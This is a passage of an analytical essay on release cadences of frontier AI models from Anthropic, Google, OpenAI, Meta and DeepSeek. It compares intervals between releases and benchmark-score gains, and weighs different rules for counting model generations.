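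Anthropic released no Opus models between Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 and Opus 4 in May 2025. Counting every model that became Anthropic's best divides that period into four intervals with a mean of 111 days. This count reflects progress much better, because 15.3 of the 16.5 points gained between Claude 3 Opus and Opus 4 had been gained by the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That model, Anthropic's first to use extended reasoning, brought the largest single gain, 7.5 points. Opus 4 added 1.2 points, less than the uncertainty in the scores.

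The October 2024 update is easy to miss because Anthropic kept the name Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Leaving it out would merge two intervals into one of 249 days. The update gained 4.3 points over the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, more than the 3.5 points that model had gained over Claude 3 Opus.

Sonnet took the lead again on 29 September 2025, when Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5, which scored 146.9 to Opus 4.1's 144.4. It stayed ahead for 56 days, until Opus 4.5 came out.

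### The Opus tier by itself

Following one tier avoids the question of which model leads the range. Since Claude 4, Opus has had the most releases of any tier:

| Model | Released | Days since previous Opus | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | – | 143.0 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 75 | 144.4 |
| Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 111 | 150.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 73 | 155.0 |
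| Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | 70 | 155.9 |
| Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 42 | 157.7 |
| Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | 57 | 161.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 22 September 2026 | 60 | – |

The mean and median of the seven intervals are both 70 days. The last three are shorter than any of the first four, but seven is a small sample for judging a trend.

Anthropic's numbering doesn't track these gains. Opus 4.6 gained 5.0 points over 4.5, while Opus 4.7 gained only 0.9 over 4.6. Opus 5 was the only one of these models to get a new whole number, but its gain of 3.9 points over 4.8 was smaller than those of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Opus also skipped from 4.1 to 4.5, to match Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had released earlier that autumn.

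Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) confirm the launch dates from Opus 4.5 onwards. The dates in model identifiers can be earlier than the launch. Opus 4's is eight days early, and Opus 4.5's, 1 November 2025, is 23 days early. Using the identifier dates for these two models would change the first three intervals from 75, 111 and 73 days to 83, 88 and 96, making them appear to lengthen steadily. Opus 4.6's identifier contains no date, so it can't be used this way.

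Anthropic's other tiers have kept different schedules. The successive gaps between Sonnet 4, 4.5, 4.6, 5 and 5.5 were 130, 141, 133 and 90 days, a mean of 124. Haiku went straight from 4.5 to 5.5, a gap of 357 days, so measuring Anthropic's pace by Haiku alone would understate it at about one model a year.

### Mythos Preview and Fable 5

In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, in a new tier above Opus. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company offered it only to a limited group of cybersecurity defenders and providers of critical software, under Project Glasswing. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic considered all existing safeguards inadequate at the time, but released a public version less than three months later.

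That public version was Claude Fable 5. Anthropic launched it on 9 June together with Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted for approved organisations. In the launch post, Anthropic said it had spent the intervening months improving those safeguards. Separate AI systems called classifiers check each request to Fable. If a request concerns cybersecurity, most areas of biology and chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a rival, Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic estimated this would happen in fewer than 5% of sessions.

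If only models that ordinary customers could use are counted, the fifth generation starts on 9 June and Mythos Preview is excluded. Anthropic's own researchers and the Glasswing partners had the new level of capability in April at the latest. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger in most cases, so most of the advance had already happened by then. The interval from Claude 4 to Mythos Preview was between 314 and 343 days, depending on the day in April, so the wait shortened from 444 days by more than it did by the public dates.

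Even after the June launch, an outside researcher using an ordinary account to study cyberattacks would mostly have received answers from Opus 4.8, which had been on sale since May. Only organisations with access to Mythos could test the new model's abilities in that field.

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, Anthropic suspended access to both new models, following what the news site ProPakistani described as a US government directive. It restored access on 1 July, 19 days later.

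The date to use is still 9 June. *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic's reference page for developers, lists it as the release date and includes a promise not to retire the model for at least a year from that day. Dating the model from its return would lengthen the interval since Claude 4 to 405 days. It would also make Sonnet 5, which came out on 30 June while Fable was offline, the first model of the fifth generation.

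Fable 5 was Anthropic's newest model in its tier for 84 days, but customers could use it for only 65 of them. The other 19 days matter to anyone measuring how long people had to study the model.

Release dates also mattered in a dispute over Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot released on 16 July. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said Moonshot had built it by distilling Fable 5, which means training it on Fable 5's outputs. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Braden Hancock, a researcher at the Laude Institute, replied that Fable 5 hadn't been public long enough for anyone to collect the data, train a model and release it. Kimi K3 launched 37 days after Fable 5, but Fable 5 had been available for only about 18 of those days.

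Some subscribers had to wait even longer. Anthropic originally planned to include Fable 5 in its paid plans for only two weeks because it was unsure it had enough computing capacity. In mid-July, Willison (2026) welcomed the news that the $100 and $200 monthly plans would include it, and noted that the $20 plan still wouldn't. These pricing changes don't affect the release date, because programmers could pay for the model by the token from the first day.

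Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, each with a matching Mythos model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) is dated 9 November, but Gangwar's *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (2026) reported the launch late that evening in New York, when it was already 10 November in Europe. A database that records press reports in European time could therefore be a day late. Anthropic's release notes have no entry for Mythos Preview or Fable 5.2, so they aren't enough by themselves.

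The two updates changed more than one would expect from their version numbers. Fable 5's training data ended in January 2026, while Fable 5.1's knowledge runs to June. As with GPT-6.2 Astra, the later date doesn't prove that the model has a new base. *Behold Mythos!* lists the size, design, data and training methods of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as undisclosed, so nobody outside the company can reliably count Claude's base models.

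Fable 5.2 made large gains over 5.1 in Anthropic's own testing. Its score rose from 27.6% to 64.9% on RoboDojo Sim, a robotics simulation, and from 17.9% to 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, a test of freelance work. The score rose less on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, from 65.6% to 74.2%.

### What a second top tier does to the count

Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 came out 12 days apart. The interval is this short only because the list combines two tiers with separate schedules. It doesn't reflect how long Fable took to build, since partners had been able to use a model of the same class since April.

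Up to that point, the new tier barely changes the average. Over its latest full generation, from Opus 4 to Fable 5, Anthropic released a new leading model every 55 days on average, counting every model that became the best Claude on general sale. OpenAI averaged 56 days over its own latest full generation, from GPT-5 to GPT-6. Each average covers seven intervals.

After June, the intervals depend much more on which tiers are counted. The following figures exclude Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 because each came out on the same day as a Fable model.

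| Models counted | Period | Releases | Mean interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every tier | 9 June to 9 November 2026 | 8 | 22 days |
| Fable and Opus | 9 June to 9 November 2026 | 5 | 38 days |
| Opus only | 28 May to 22 September 2026 | 3 | 59 days |
| Fable only | 9 June to 9 November 2026 | 3 | 77 days |

The arithmetic is the same as for pooling two companies. If one tier gets a new model every 60 days and another every 75, the combined rate is

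$$\frac{1}{60} + \frac{1}{75} = 0.03 \text{ releases per day}$$

or one release about every 33 days.

The added tier explains most of a speed-up in Anthropic's releases reported in September 2026. *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, calculated that Anthropic had gone from a release every 46 days in the first half of the year to one every 26 days in the second, and attributed the change to AI helping to build its successors. It counted eight Anthropic flagships by 22 September but did not list them. Opus accounts for only five, so at least three must have come from other tiers, and Anthropic had added Fable in the middle of the period.

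新智元 illustrates the speed-up with only the release dates of Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, which came out at intervals of 57 and 60 days. Opus releases had become somewhat more frequent since 2025, but they were still much further apart than 26 days.

Counting only the top tier from now on could miss changes in the best Claude model, just as counting only Opus would have in 2024. Opus 5 was already close to Fable 5. On CursorBench, a programming test, *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives Opus 5 a score of 70% and Fable 5 a score of 70.5%, but Opus 5 cost $8.23 per task and Fable 5 cost $17.32.

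Opus 5.5 then overtook Fable 5.1 three weeks after Fable 5.1 launched. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5* claims only that the new model matches Fable 5.1 on most work. But in the later comparison on the Fable 5.2 product page, Opus 5.5 scores higher than Fable 5.1 on every test except one of the two measures of office work, where it is 0.3 points behind. The best Claude on general sale was again a model from a cheaper tier, this time for the 48 days until Fable 5.2.

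## Gemini, with Llama and DeepSeek for comparison

Google has released a new whole-numbered Gemini generation about once a year. Gemini 1.0 came out on 6 December 2023, Gemini 2.0 on 11 December 2024, Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025 and Gemini 4 on 13 October 2026. Measured from the first day the public could use a model from each generation, the intervals are 371, 342 and 329 days, with a mean of 347. OpenAI's last three whole-number intervals varied far more, at 1,020, 877 and 392 days.

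Google also released several better models between the whole numbers:

| Model | First open to the public | Days since previous | General availability | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 6 December 2023 | – | – | 116.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9 April 2024 | 125 | 23 May 2024 | 127.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (updated) | 24 September 2024 | 168 | 24 September 2024 | 132.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11 December 2024 | 78 | 5 February 2025 | 135.2 |
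| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 104 | 17 June 2025 | 144.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 238 | never | 153.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 93 | still in preview on 16 November 2026 | 154.6 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October 2026 | 236 | 13 October 2026 | – |

Most of the dates come from Google's changelog for developers. The Gemini 1.0 date comes from Wikipedia's *Gemini (language model)*, and the Gemini 4 date comes from Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. Gemini 1.0 reached the API on 13 December 2023, a week after its launch. Counting from that day would shorten the first interval to 364 days. The scores are from Epoch AI, which tested a May 2024 version of the first 1.5 Pro.

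The seven intervals in the table have a mean of 149 days and a median of 125. Most of the measured progress came with the point releases, so the yearly whole-number versions are a poor guide to when Gemini improved most. The score rose by 36.1 points from Gemini 1.0 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro. The two versions of 1.5 Pro added 15.8 of these, and 2.5 Pro had added another 10.7 by June 2025, when Google released an improved version. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored only 2.5 points higher than the updated 1.5 Pro, a difference well within the uncertainty of its score.

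### Preview and general availability

Google usually releases a model to developers as an "experimental" or "preview" version, then declares it generally available once it considers the model stable enough for companies to build products on. Gemini 2.0 Flash took 56 days to get from the first stage to the second, and Gemini 2.5 Pro took 84.

The interval between Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro is 104 days from preview to preview and 132 days from general release to general release. Mixing the two types of date widens the range. The general release of 2.0 Flash came only 48 days before the preview of 2.5 Pro, while the preview of 2.0 Flash came 188 days before the general release of 2.5 Pro. A list that doesn't specify which type of date it uses could give any of these four intervals.

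General availability is nearly unusable for dating whole-number generations, because Gemini 3 Pro never reached it. Google shut the model down on 9 March 2026, after 111 days in preview, and sent its users to the preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro. The first text model in the Gemini 3 series to become generally available was 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small, low-cost model, on 7 May 2026. Counting from general availability would lengthen the interval between Gemini 2 and Gemini 3 from 342 days to 456, and shorten the interval between Gemini 3 and Gemini 4 from 329 to 159. It would also place the release of Gemini 3 59 days after Google shut down Gemini 3 Pro, the model that introduced the generation.

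The preview date is the better one to use because Google treated the preview as its current model. In January 2026, it redirected the API name for "the latest Gemini Pro" to Gemini 3 Pro Preview.

The disadvantage is that a preview can change while people are using it. Google released new previews of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 6 May and 5 June 2025, and automatically moved customers from the March preview to the May one. Epoch AI scores the March, May and June versions at 144.6, 143.0 and 145.8, so the May version may have been slightly worse than the one it replaced. Google has also released experimental models with no version number, including two a week apart in November 2024 that were named only for their dates. A count of numbered releases leaves out both.

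### When the smaller model comes first

The second Gemini generation began with the smaller Flash model. Gemini 2.0 Pro followed on 5 February 2025, but only as an experimental version. Counting only Pro models would change the intervals before and after Gemini 2.0 from 371 and 342 days to 427 and 286, and the yearly pattern would look much less regular.

Dating the Gemini 2.0 generation from its Pro model makes little sense, because Pro wasn't measurably better than Flash. Pro scored 135.6 on Epoch AI's index, and the version of 2.0 Flash that Google released the same day scored 135.8. For Gemini 3, however, Google released Pro first, 29 days before Flash.

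Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May 2026 but never released the larger Gemini 3.5 Pro. At its developer conference that month, chief executive Sundar Pichai said that Pro would follow in June, according to *消息称谷歌已搁置发布Gemini 3.5 Pro AI模型* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The model still wasn't out in mid-July, and Bloomberg reported that its coding ability was part of the reason (Southern, 2026, *Gemini 3.5 Pro Delayed Over Coding, Bloomberg Reports*). By September Google had abandoned the model. 华尔街见闻's *Gemini 3.8，明日登场*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal report, says 3.5 Pro had turned out worse than Google's own Flash models.

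The same article reports that Google put Flash first because it needed less computing. It also reports that the company had been devoting more staff and computing to coding since the start of the year, particularly to reinforcement learning.

The Flash models did arrive quickly:

| Model | Released | Days since previous |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19 May 2026 | – |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 21 July 2026 | 63 |
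| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 August 2026 | 23 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 September 2026 | 20 |

*Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (Shao, 2026) contrasts these releases with the missing flagship. The three intervals between them average 35 days. In July, Pichai said Google was aiming to release Flash models "almost at a monthly cadence", and the next two intervals were each shorter than a month.

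Whether these models count as flagship releases is debatable. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 154.4 on Epoch AI's index and 3.6 Flash scored 154.1, about the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro's 154.6, so neither was clearly Google's best model. But Google described 3.5 Flash as its most intelligent model for sustained work on coding and agent tasks, and customers waiting for a better Pro model had nothing else new to use. The latest full generation, from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 4, has two intervals averaging 165 days without the Flash models, or six averaging 55 days with them. OpenAI and Anthropic averaged 56 and 55 days over their own latest full generations, so Google's average interval is about the same as theirs if the Flash models are counted and about three times as long if they are not.

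The cancellation of Gemini 3.5 Pro also affects the release intervals. If Google had released it on June 30, the 236 days between 3.1 Pro and Gemini 4 would have been two intervals of 131 and 105 days. The interval between whole-number versions would still have been 329 days, assuming that finishing 3.5 Pro didn't delay Gemini 4.

### Dating Gemini 4

Google introduced the first Gemini 4 model on 30 September, describing it as "rolling out soon" in *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026). *Google unveils Gemini 4 Argon, its new frontier model* (Kitson, 2026) reported on 5 October that the model went first to trusted cybersecurity defenders. They got it through the limited-access Fairwind Program. Google opened the model to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 13 October with a second post, also titled *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026).

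Google announced Gemini 4 Argon 316 days after Gemini 3 Pro and released it to the public after 329 days. Google's post and its cloud release notes both date the public release to Tuesday 13 October, although a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Launches Flagship AI Model Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) puts it on a Wednesday. *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which surveys current models as of 1 October, correctly lists Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.8 Flash as Google's offerings, since ordinary customers couldn't yet use Argon.

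The 329-day interval is the shortest of the three for Gemini, although Reuters described Argon as arriving after months of delays and a change of leadership at Google DeepMind. The delays people had noticed were mainly to 3.5 Pro, which is left out when only whole-number versions are counted. In July, 9to5Google's *What Google has teased about Gemini 4* (2026) used past releases to predict that Gemini 4 would arrive in November or December. It came at least 19 days before that window.

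Google may have hurried Gemini 4. In August, when Gemini 3.5 Pro was two months late, the research firm SemiAnalysis suggested that Google might start promoting Gemini 4 early to fill the gap. SemiAnalysis also noted, according to 凤凰网, that Google had fallen to eighth place among developers on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. That would have been a strong reason to move quickly, though it doesn't show that Google changed its schedule. The ranking does show that a developer can release whole-number versions at regular intervals and still fall behind the frontier between them.

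Gemini 4 is a new generation by name and, if Google carried out its stated plan, also by base model. 9to5Google quotes Pichai as saying that the next generation would need "much larger base models", and Google called Gemini 4's training its "most ambitious pre-training run yet". In late July, less than three months before the public release, Pichai said the company was still training the model.

Counting within the new generation will be harder. The News International's *Google launches Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* (2026) notes that Argon introduced a scheme that names each model after a chemical element. Gemini 4 Carbon followed on 10 November, Hydrogen on 12 November and Neon on 18 November. Treated as one sequence, the four models are 28, 2 and 6 days apart.

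Google Cloud describes Hydrogen as built for speed and efficiency and Neon as a strong model with quick responses, so both look like smaller tiers. Carbon's place is less clear because Google Cloud calls it a frontier model for complex, real-world tasks, almost exactly as it describes Argon. If Carbon is an improved Argon, Google replaced its flagship after 28 days. If it is a separate tier, Google had not yet released its next flagship when Neon came out. Version numbers such as 4.0 and 4.1 would have shown which is correct.

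### Llama and Muse

Meta, the owner of Facebook, released four numbered generations of its Llama models and then changed the name to Muse. Neither Meta nor DeepSeek was usually at the frontier, but both have released enough models to show what whole-number intervals look like elsewhere. These are the dates and scores given by Epoch AI, using the best-scoring model at each launch:

| Generation | Released | Days since previous | ECI score |
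|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | 24 February 2023 | – | 109.7 |
| Llama 2 | 18 July 2023 | 144 | 113.6 |
| Llama 3 | 18 April 2024 | 275 | 122.6 |
| Llama 4 | 5 April 2025 | 352 | 133.0 |
| Muse Spark | 8 April 2026 | 368 | 152.6 |

Each interval was longer than the one before, and each gain was larger. Including Muse Spark requires some judgement, because its name contains neither "Llama" nor "5". A strict count of whole-number versions would end at Llama 4.

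Meta moved its AI work into a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, in mid-2025, after Llama 4 had disappointed many developers. The wait after Llama 4 was only 16 days longer than the one between Llama 3 and Llama 4, so the reorganisation can't explain much of its length unless Meta would otherwise have sped up.

A bigger change was that Meta stopped releasing updates between generations. In the 352 days between Llama 3 and Llama 4, it released Llama 3.1 after 96 days, Llama 3.2 after another 63 and Llama 3.3 after another 73. The largest Llama 3.1 model scored 129.0 on the index, one point below Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the leader. Epoch AI lists no Meta model in the 368 days between Llama 4 and Muse Spark.

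Meta resumed updates in 2026. Muse Spark 1.1 came out on 9 July, 92 days after the first Muse Spark, and version 1.2 was out by 11 August. Meta introduced Muse Wonder, a more capable model, on 12 October. These three intervals total 187 days and average 62, compared with an average of 77 for the Llama 3 updates in 2024. Meta was releasing models much faster than in 2025, but only modestly faster than in 2024.

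It is unclear whether Muse Wonder starts a new generation. Google Cloud lists it as version 1.0 alongside Muse Spark 1.3, which suggests it is a separate tier with its own numbering. Counting it as a new generation would give Meta an interval of 187 days between whole-number versions, about half the previous one.

### DeepSeek

DeepSeek released V2 on 7 May 2024, V3 on 26 December 2024 and V4-Pro on 24 April 2026. The second interval (484 days) was more than twice as long as the first (233 days).

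DeepSeek's V4 took much longer than V3, and the usual explanation is limited access to advanced chips. This is reasonable, since US export controls prevent the company from buying Nvidia's best products, but the controls were already in force before V2, so they can't by themselves explain the longer interval.

Epoch AI lists five DeepSeek releases between V3 and V4-Pro: the reasoning model R1, updated versions of V3 and R1, V3.2-Exp and V3.2. Counting them divides the 484-day gap into six intervals averaging 81 days. By December 2025, V3.2 had reached 146.5 on the index, 13.4 points above the original V3. V4-Pro added another 2.8, so more than four-fifths of the gain from V3 to V4-Pro came before the version number reached 4.

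DeepSeek's smaller tier then overtook its larger one, much as Claude Sonnet and Gemini Flash had done. An updated V4 Flash came out on 31 July 2026, 98 days after V4-Pro, and scored 154.4 to V4-Pro's 149.2. Wu and colleagues also list an update to V4-Pro on 13 August and a new V4.1-Flash on 10 September.

A cloud provider's catalogue is a poor source for release dates. Google Cloud added V4.1-Flash on 14 October, 34 days after DeepSeek released it, and Muse Wonder on 9 November, 28 days after Meta introduced it. Delays that long would nearly double some of the gaps between updates.

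Google's latest interval between whole-number versions was 13 days shorter than its previous one, Meta's was 16 days longer if Muse Spark counts as the successor to Llama 4, and DeepSeek's more than doubled. OpenAI's fell much more, from 877 days to 392, but this brought it close to the yearly interval that Google and Meta already had. OpenAI's drop is therefore weak evidence that developers in general are releasing whole-number versions faster.

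## How to count releases between whole numbers

The latest whole-number intervals at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all about a year long, and each company released other models in between. There are four reasonable ways to treat those models. A person can ignore them, count the ones with a new base model, count the ones that set a capability record, or disregard names and count fixed steps of capability. These are the totals for OpenAI's models after GPT-4, up to and including GPT-6 Astra:

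| Rule | Count |
|---|---|
| Whole-number versions | 2 |
| New base models | at least 3, probably more |
| Capability records | 13 |
| Steps as large as the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 1.7 |

GPT-6 Astra came out 1,269 days after GPT-4. The average generation over that period lasted 98 days if every record counts as a new generation, and about 760 days if a generation has to be as big as the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

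### Ignoring point releases

The best argument for ignoring point releases is that Epoch AI's comparison showed GPT-4 was very different from GPT-3, and GPT-5 was very different from GPT-4.

The steps between whole-number releases vary in size. GPT-5 scored 24 points above GPT-4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 166, only 16 points above GPT-5.

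A point release can also improve a model almost as much as a new whole-number release. GPT-6 Astra scored six points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on the revised Intelligence Index, and GPT-6.2 Astra gained another five, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). A count of only whole-number releases leaves out GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Counting base models

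A new base model gives researchers a good reason to repeat their tests, because the developer has to reapply fixes that worked on the old network to one trained on different data. Counting base models also avoids counting one model twice under two names, such as Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

Outsiders usually can't tell which models have a new base, and prices are a poor clue. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra launched at 2.5 times GPT-5.6 Sol's price per token, which would fit a larger network. GPT-6.2 Astra then cost 20% less than GPT-6 Astra, which could mean OpenAI had made the model smaller, found a cheaper way to run it, or accepted a lower profit.

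Even with full disclosure, this rule would miss some of the largest changes. DeepSeek-R1 reused an existing base model, yet it gained three times as much on the index as GPT-5.5, which had a new base model.

### Counting capability records

A capability record is the first chance for anyone outside the labs to study a model that capable. Counting records leaves out cheap small models and releases that only catch up with a rival. Anyone can do the count from public data. Epoch AI's scores of 1 September 2026 give these records since the first reasoning models:

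| Model | Released | Days since previous record | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | – | – |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 96 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 March 2025 | 104 | 2.0 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 16 | 2.4 |
| o3-pro | 10 June 2025 | 55 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 58 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | 61 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 42 | 2.8 |
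| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 23 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 56 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 28 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 49 | 3.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 47 | 0.8 |

The dates are from Epoch AI, and those for o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are several days later than the first public release. After o1-mini, there were 12 more records in 635 days. On average, a new record came every 53 days and added 2.2 points.

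The rule's main fault is that it gives every record equal weight. The six-point gain from o1-mini to o1 counts the same as GPT-5 Pro's 0.3-point gain over GPT-5, which is far smaller than the uncertainty in either score. Frequent releases make this worse, because each new model is another chance for a lucky result to set a record.

A release can also lose its place as a record when scores change. In Epoch AI's 2025 scores, the June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro was two points ahead of o3, which had come out in April. In the September 2026 scores, it is 1.2 points behind o3, so it no longer counts as having set a record.

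The rule works badly for a single developer, because whether a model sets a record depends on what rivals have already released. No Claude model set a record in the 719 days between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Fable 5. Yet nine of the models Anthropic released in that time, including its first reasoning model, each scored higher than every Claude before it. A count of records would leave out all nine, even though Anthropic's staff could learn from them.

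### Counting fixed steps

With fixed steps, every generation is the same size. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is a natural unit because many people remember both models. GPT-4 scored 126.2 and GPT-5 scored 150.0, so one generation is 23.8 points.

That is a very large change. In Epoch AI's tests on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, GPT-4 got 1% right and GPT-5 got 91%. A typical record is much smaller. Under the index's formula, a 2.2-point gain would raise a score of 50% to 55% on a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, while a 23.8-point gain would raise it to 92%.

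The best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that pace, a full step takes

$$\frac{23.8 \text{ points}}{14 \text{ points per year}} = 1.7 \text{ years}$$

or about 20 months. At the six points a year that Epoch AI measured for models without reasoning training, it would take about four years.

From GPT-4 to Fable 5 in June 2026, the best score rose from 126.2 to 162.5:

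$$\frac{162.5 - 126.2}{23.8} \approx 1.5 \text{ steps}$$

Over the same period there were 17 new records, the 13 in the table and four earlier ones. Together they added up to about one and a half times the change from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

Later releases have raised both totals. GPT-6 Astra set a record at 166, which brings the number of steps to almost 1.7. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that those two models now have the highest scores on the index. Fable 5.2 came out before GPT-6.2 Astra, so it must have set a record on release. There have now been at least 19 records since GPT-4.

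GPT-6 Astra's score is also a fair test of the 14-point trend, because Epoch AI fitted its line to models up to Fable 5. The line reaches 165.3 on the day of GPT-6 Astra's launch. In October, Stewart (2026) wrote in *The Epoch Brief* that the upward trend "continues unabated". If the trend holds, the frontier will be a full step above GPT-5 in about April 2027.

Comparing old and new scores needs some care because a score can change even if the model hasn't. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, had 161.1 points in the September data and has 162 in Lee's comparison. Epoch AI has also moved the index to a new statistical method. In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, Barry (2026) presents this method as giving better-justified uncertainty estimates.

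Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, points out a weakness in the new version. Under the index's formula, only a model of infinite capability would score exactly 100% on a benchmark, so anyone fitting it must replace perfect scores with slightly lower ones. The choice of replacement can matter a great deal, since on a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, 99.9% implies 23 more points of capability than 99%. Scores on other benchmarks dilute the effect, but it will matter more as models get perfect scores on more tests. OpenAI already reports 100% for GPT-6 Astra on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test.

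The size of the step is uncertain too, mostly because few of the benchmarks in the index suit a model as old as GPT-4. Epoch AI's 90% interval for GPT-4 runs from 120.8 to 130.1. A step could therefore be 20 to 29 points, which would take 17 to 25 months at the current pace. But the number of steps up to Fable 5 stays between 1.4 and 1.6.

A more basic objection to fixed steps is that a single score can obscure uneven progress. Epoch AI also publishes scores for mathematics and software engineering on the same scale as the main index. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 170 in mathematics, a record, but only 164 in software engineering, three points behind Claude Fable 5.1. The six points between Astra's two scores equal about five months of progress at the current pace. A researcher worried about AI that writes malicious code might reasonably count steps in software engineering alone.

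### Why frequent releases can look like faster progress

The 20-month figure depends on progress having really sped up in 2024, but a change in how often developers release models can make progress appear to speed up when it hasn't.

Suppose the best model inside a company improves steadily by 12 points a year. The company releases a model scoring 0 at the start of the first year and one scoring 12 at the start of the second. From the start of the third year, it releases its best model every month. The best score available to the public then averages 0 in the first year, 12 in the second and 29.5 in the third. Progress seems to jump from 12 points a year to 17.5 because customers get each improvement sooner, although the company's research never sped up.

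Epoch AI dealt with this problem in its April 2026 study of whether progress had accelerated. It prepared the data in four ways and checked whether the answer changed:

- Records on release: one data point for each model that beat every earlier model.
- Named releases: one data point for each main numbered model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, leaving out minor variants.
- Daily maximum: one data point for each day, showing the best score that any released model had reached.
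- Daily interpolated: one data point for each day, taken from straight lines drawn between successive records.

The straight lines remove the false speed-up. In the example, they give yearly averages of 6, 18 and 30, a steady gain of 12 a year. But they also include scores no released model had reached. On 30 October 2024, halfway between o1-mini and o1, the daily maximum was 136.6 but the interpolated score was 139.7. Interpolation is better for measuring the pace of progress, but the daily maximum better shows what outside researchers could test on a given day.

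Using one data point per model gives a month with three releases three times the weight of a month with one, so the busiest periods dominate the result. Epoch AI therefore also measured its errors day by day when it used records or named releases.

Epoch AI then compared eight possible curves, from a straight line to one that rises to infinity at a fixed date. A flexible curve can fit old data closely and still make bad forecasts. So Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early data, measured how well it predicted the next six months, added the next data point and repeated the process.

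Three of the four measures it studied showed strong evidence of acceleration: the capability index, METR's time horizon and a combined index of mathematics tests. The best forecasts came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the exact growth rate is uncertain. The main conclusions held for all four ways of preparing the data, which is good evidence that frequent releases didn't create the speed-up.

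The exception was WeirdML V2, a coding test on which a single straight line fitted best. The test gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't aimed their recent reinforcement learning at such restricted conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a real change.

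The other three measures rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where reinforcement learning works best, so progress may not have sped up as much in other work. A 20-month step is therefore a better estimate for mathematics and programming than for writing or giving advice.

The start date of the speed-up is less clear. Another Epoch AI analysis dates a 90% acceleration in the index to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models, and a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon to October 2024.

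The acceleration may also have begun at different times in different companies. The thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* argues that the 2024 acceleration was OpenAI's, and that Anthropic's models began improving faster only in late 2025. Epoch AI's scores broadly fit this. Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and by about 22 points a year from Sonnet 4.5 to Fable 5. At 22 points a year, a gain as large as the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5 takes about 13 months.

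Many people credit Anthropic's speed-up to coding agents that help its staff build new models. nostalgebraist suspects instead that Anthropic got the same boost from reasoning training that OpenAI got earlier. Anthropic had released a reasoning model in February 2025, so this explanation works only if it scaled up the method some months later. If nostalgebraist is right, the speed-up is a one-time gain that each developer gets in turn, so there is less reason to expect steps to keep getting shorter.

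### What makes a release a new trial

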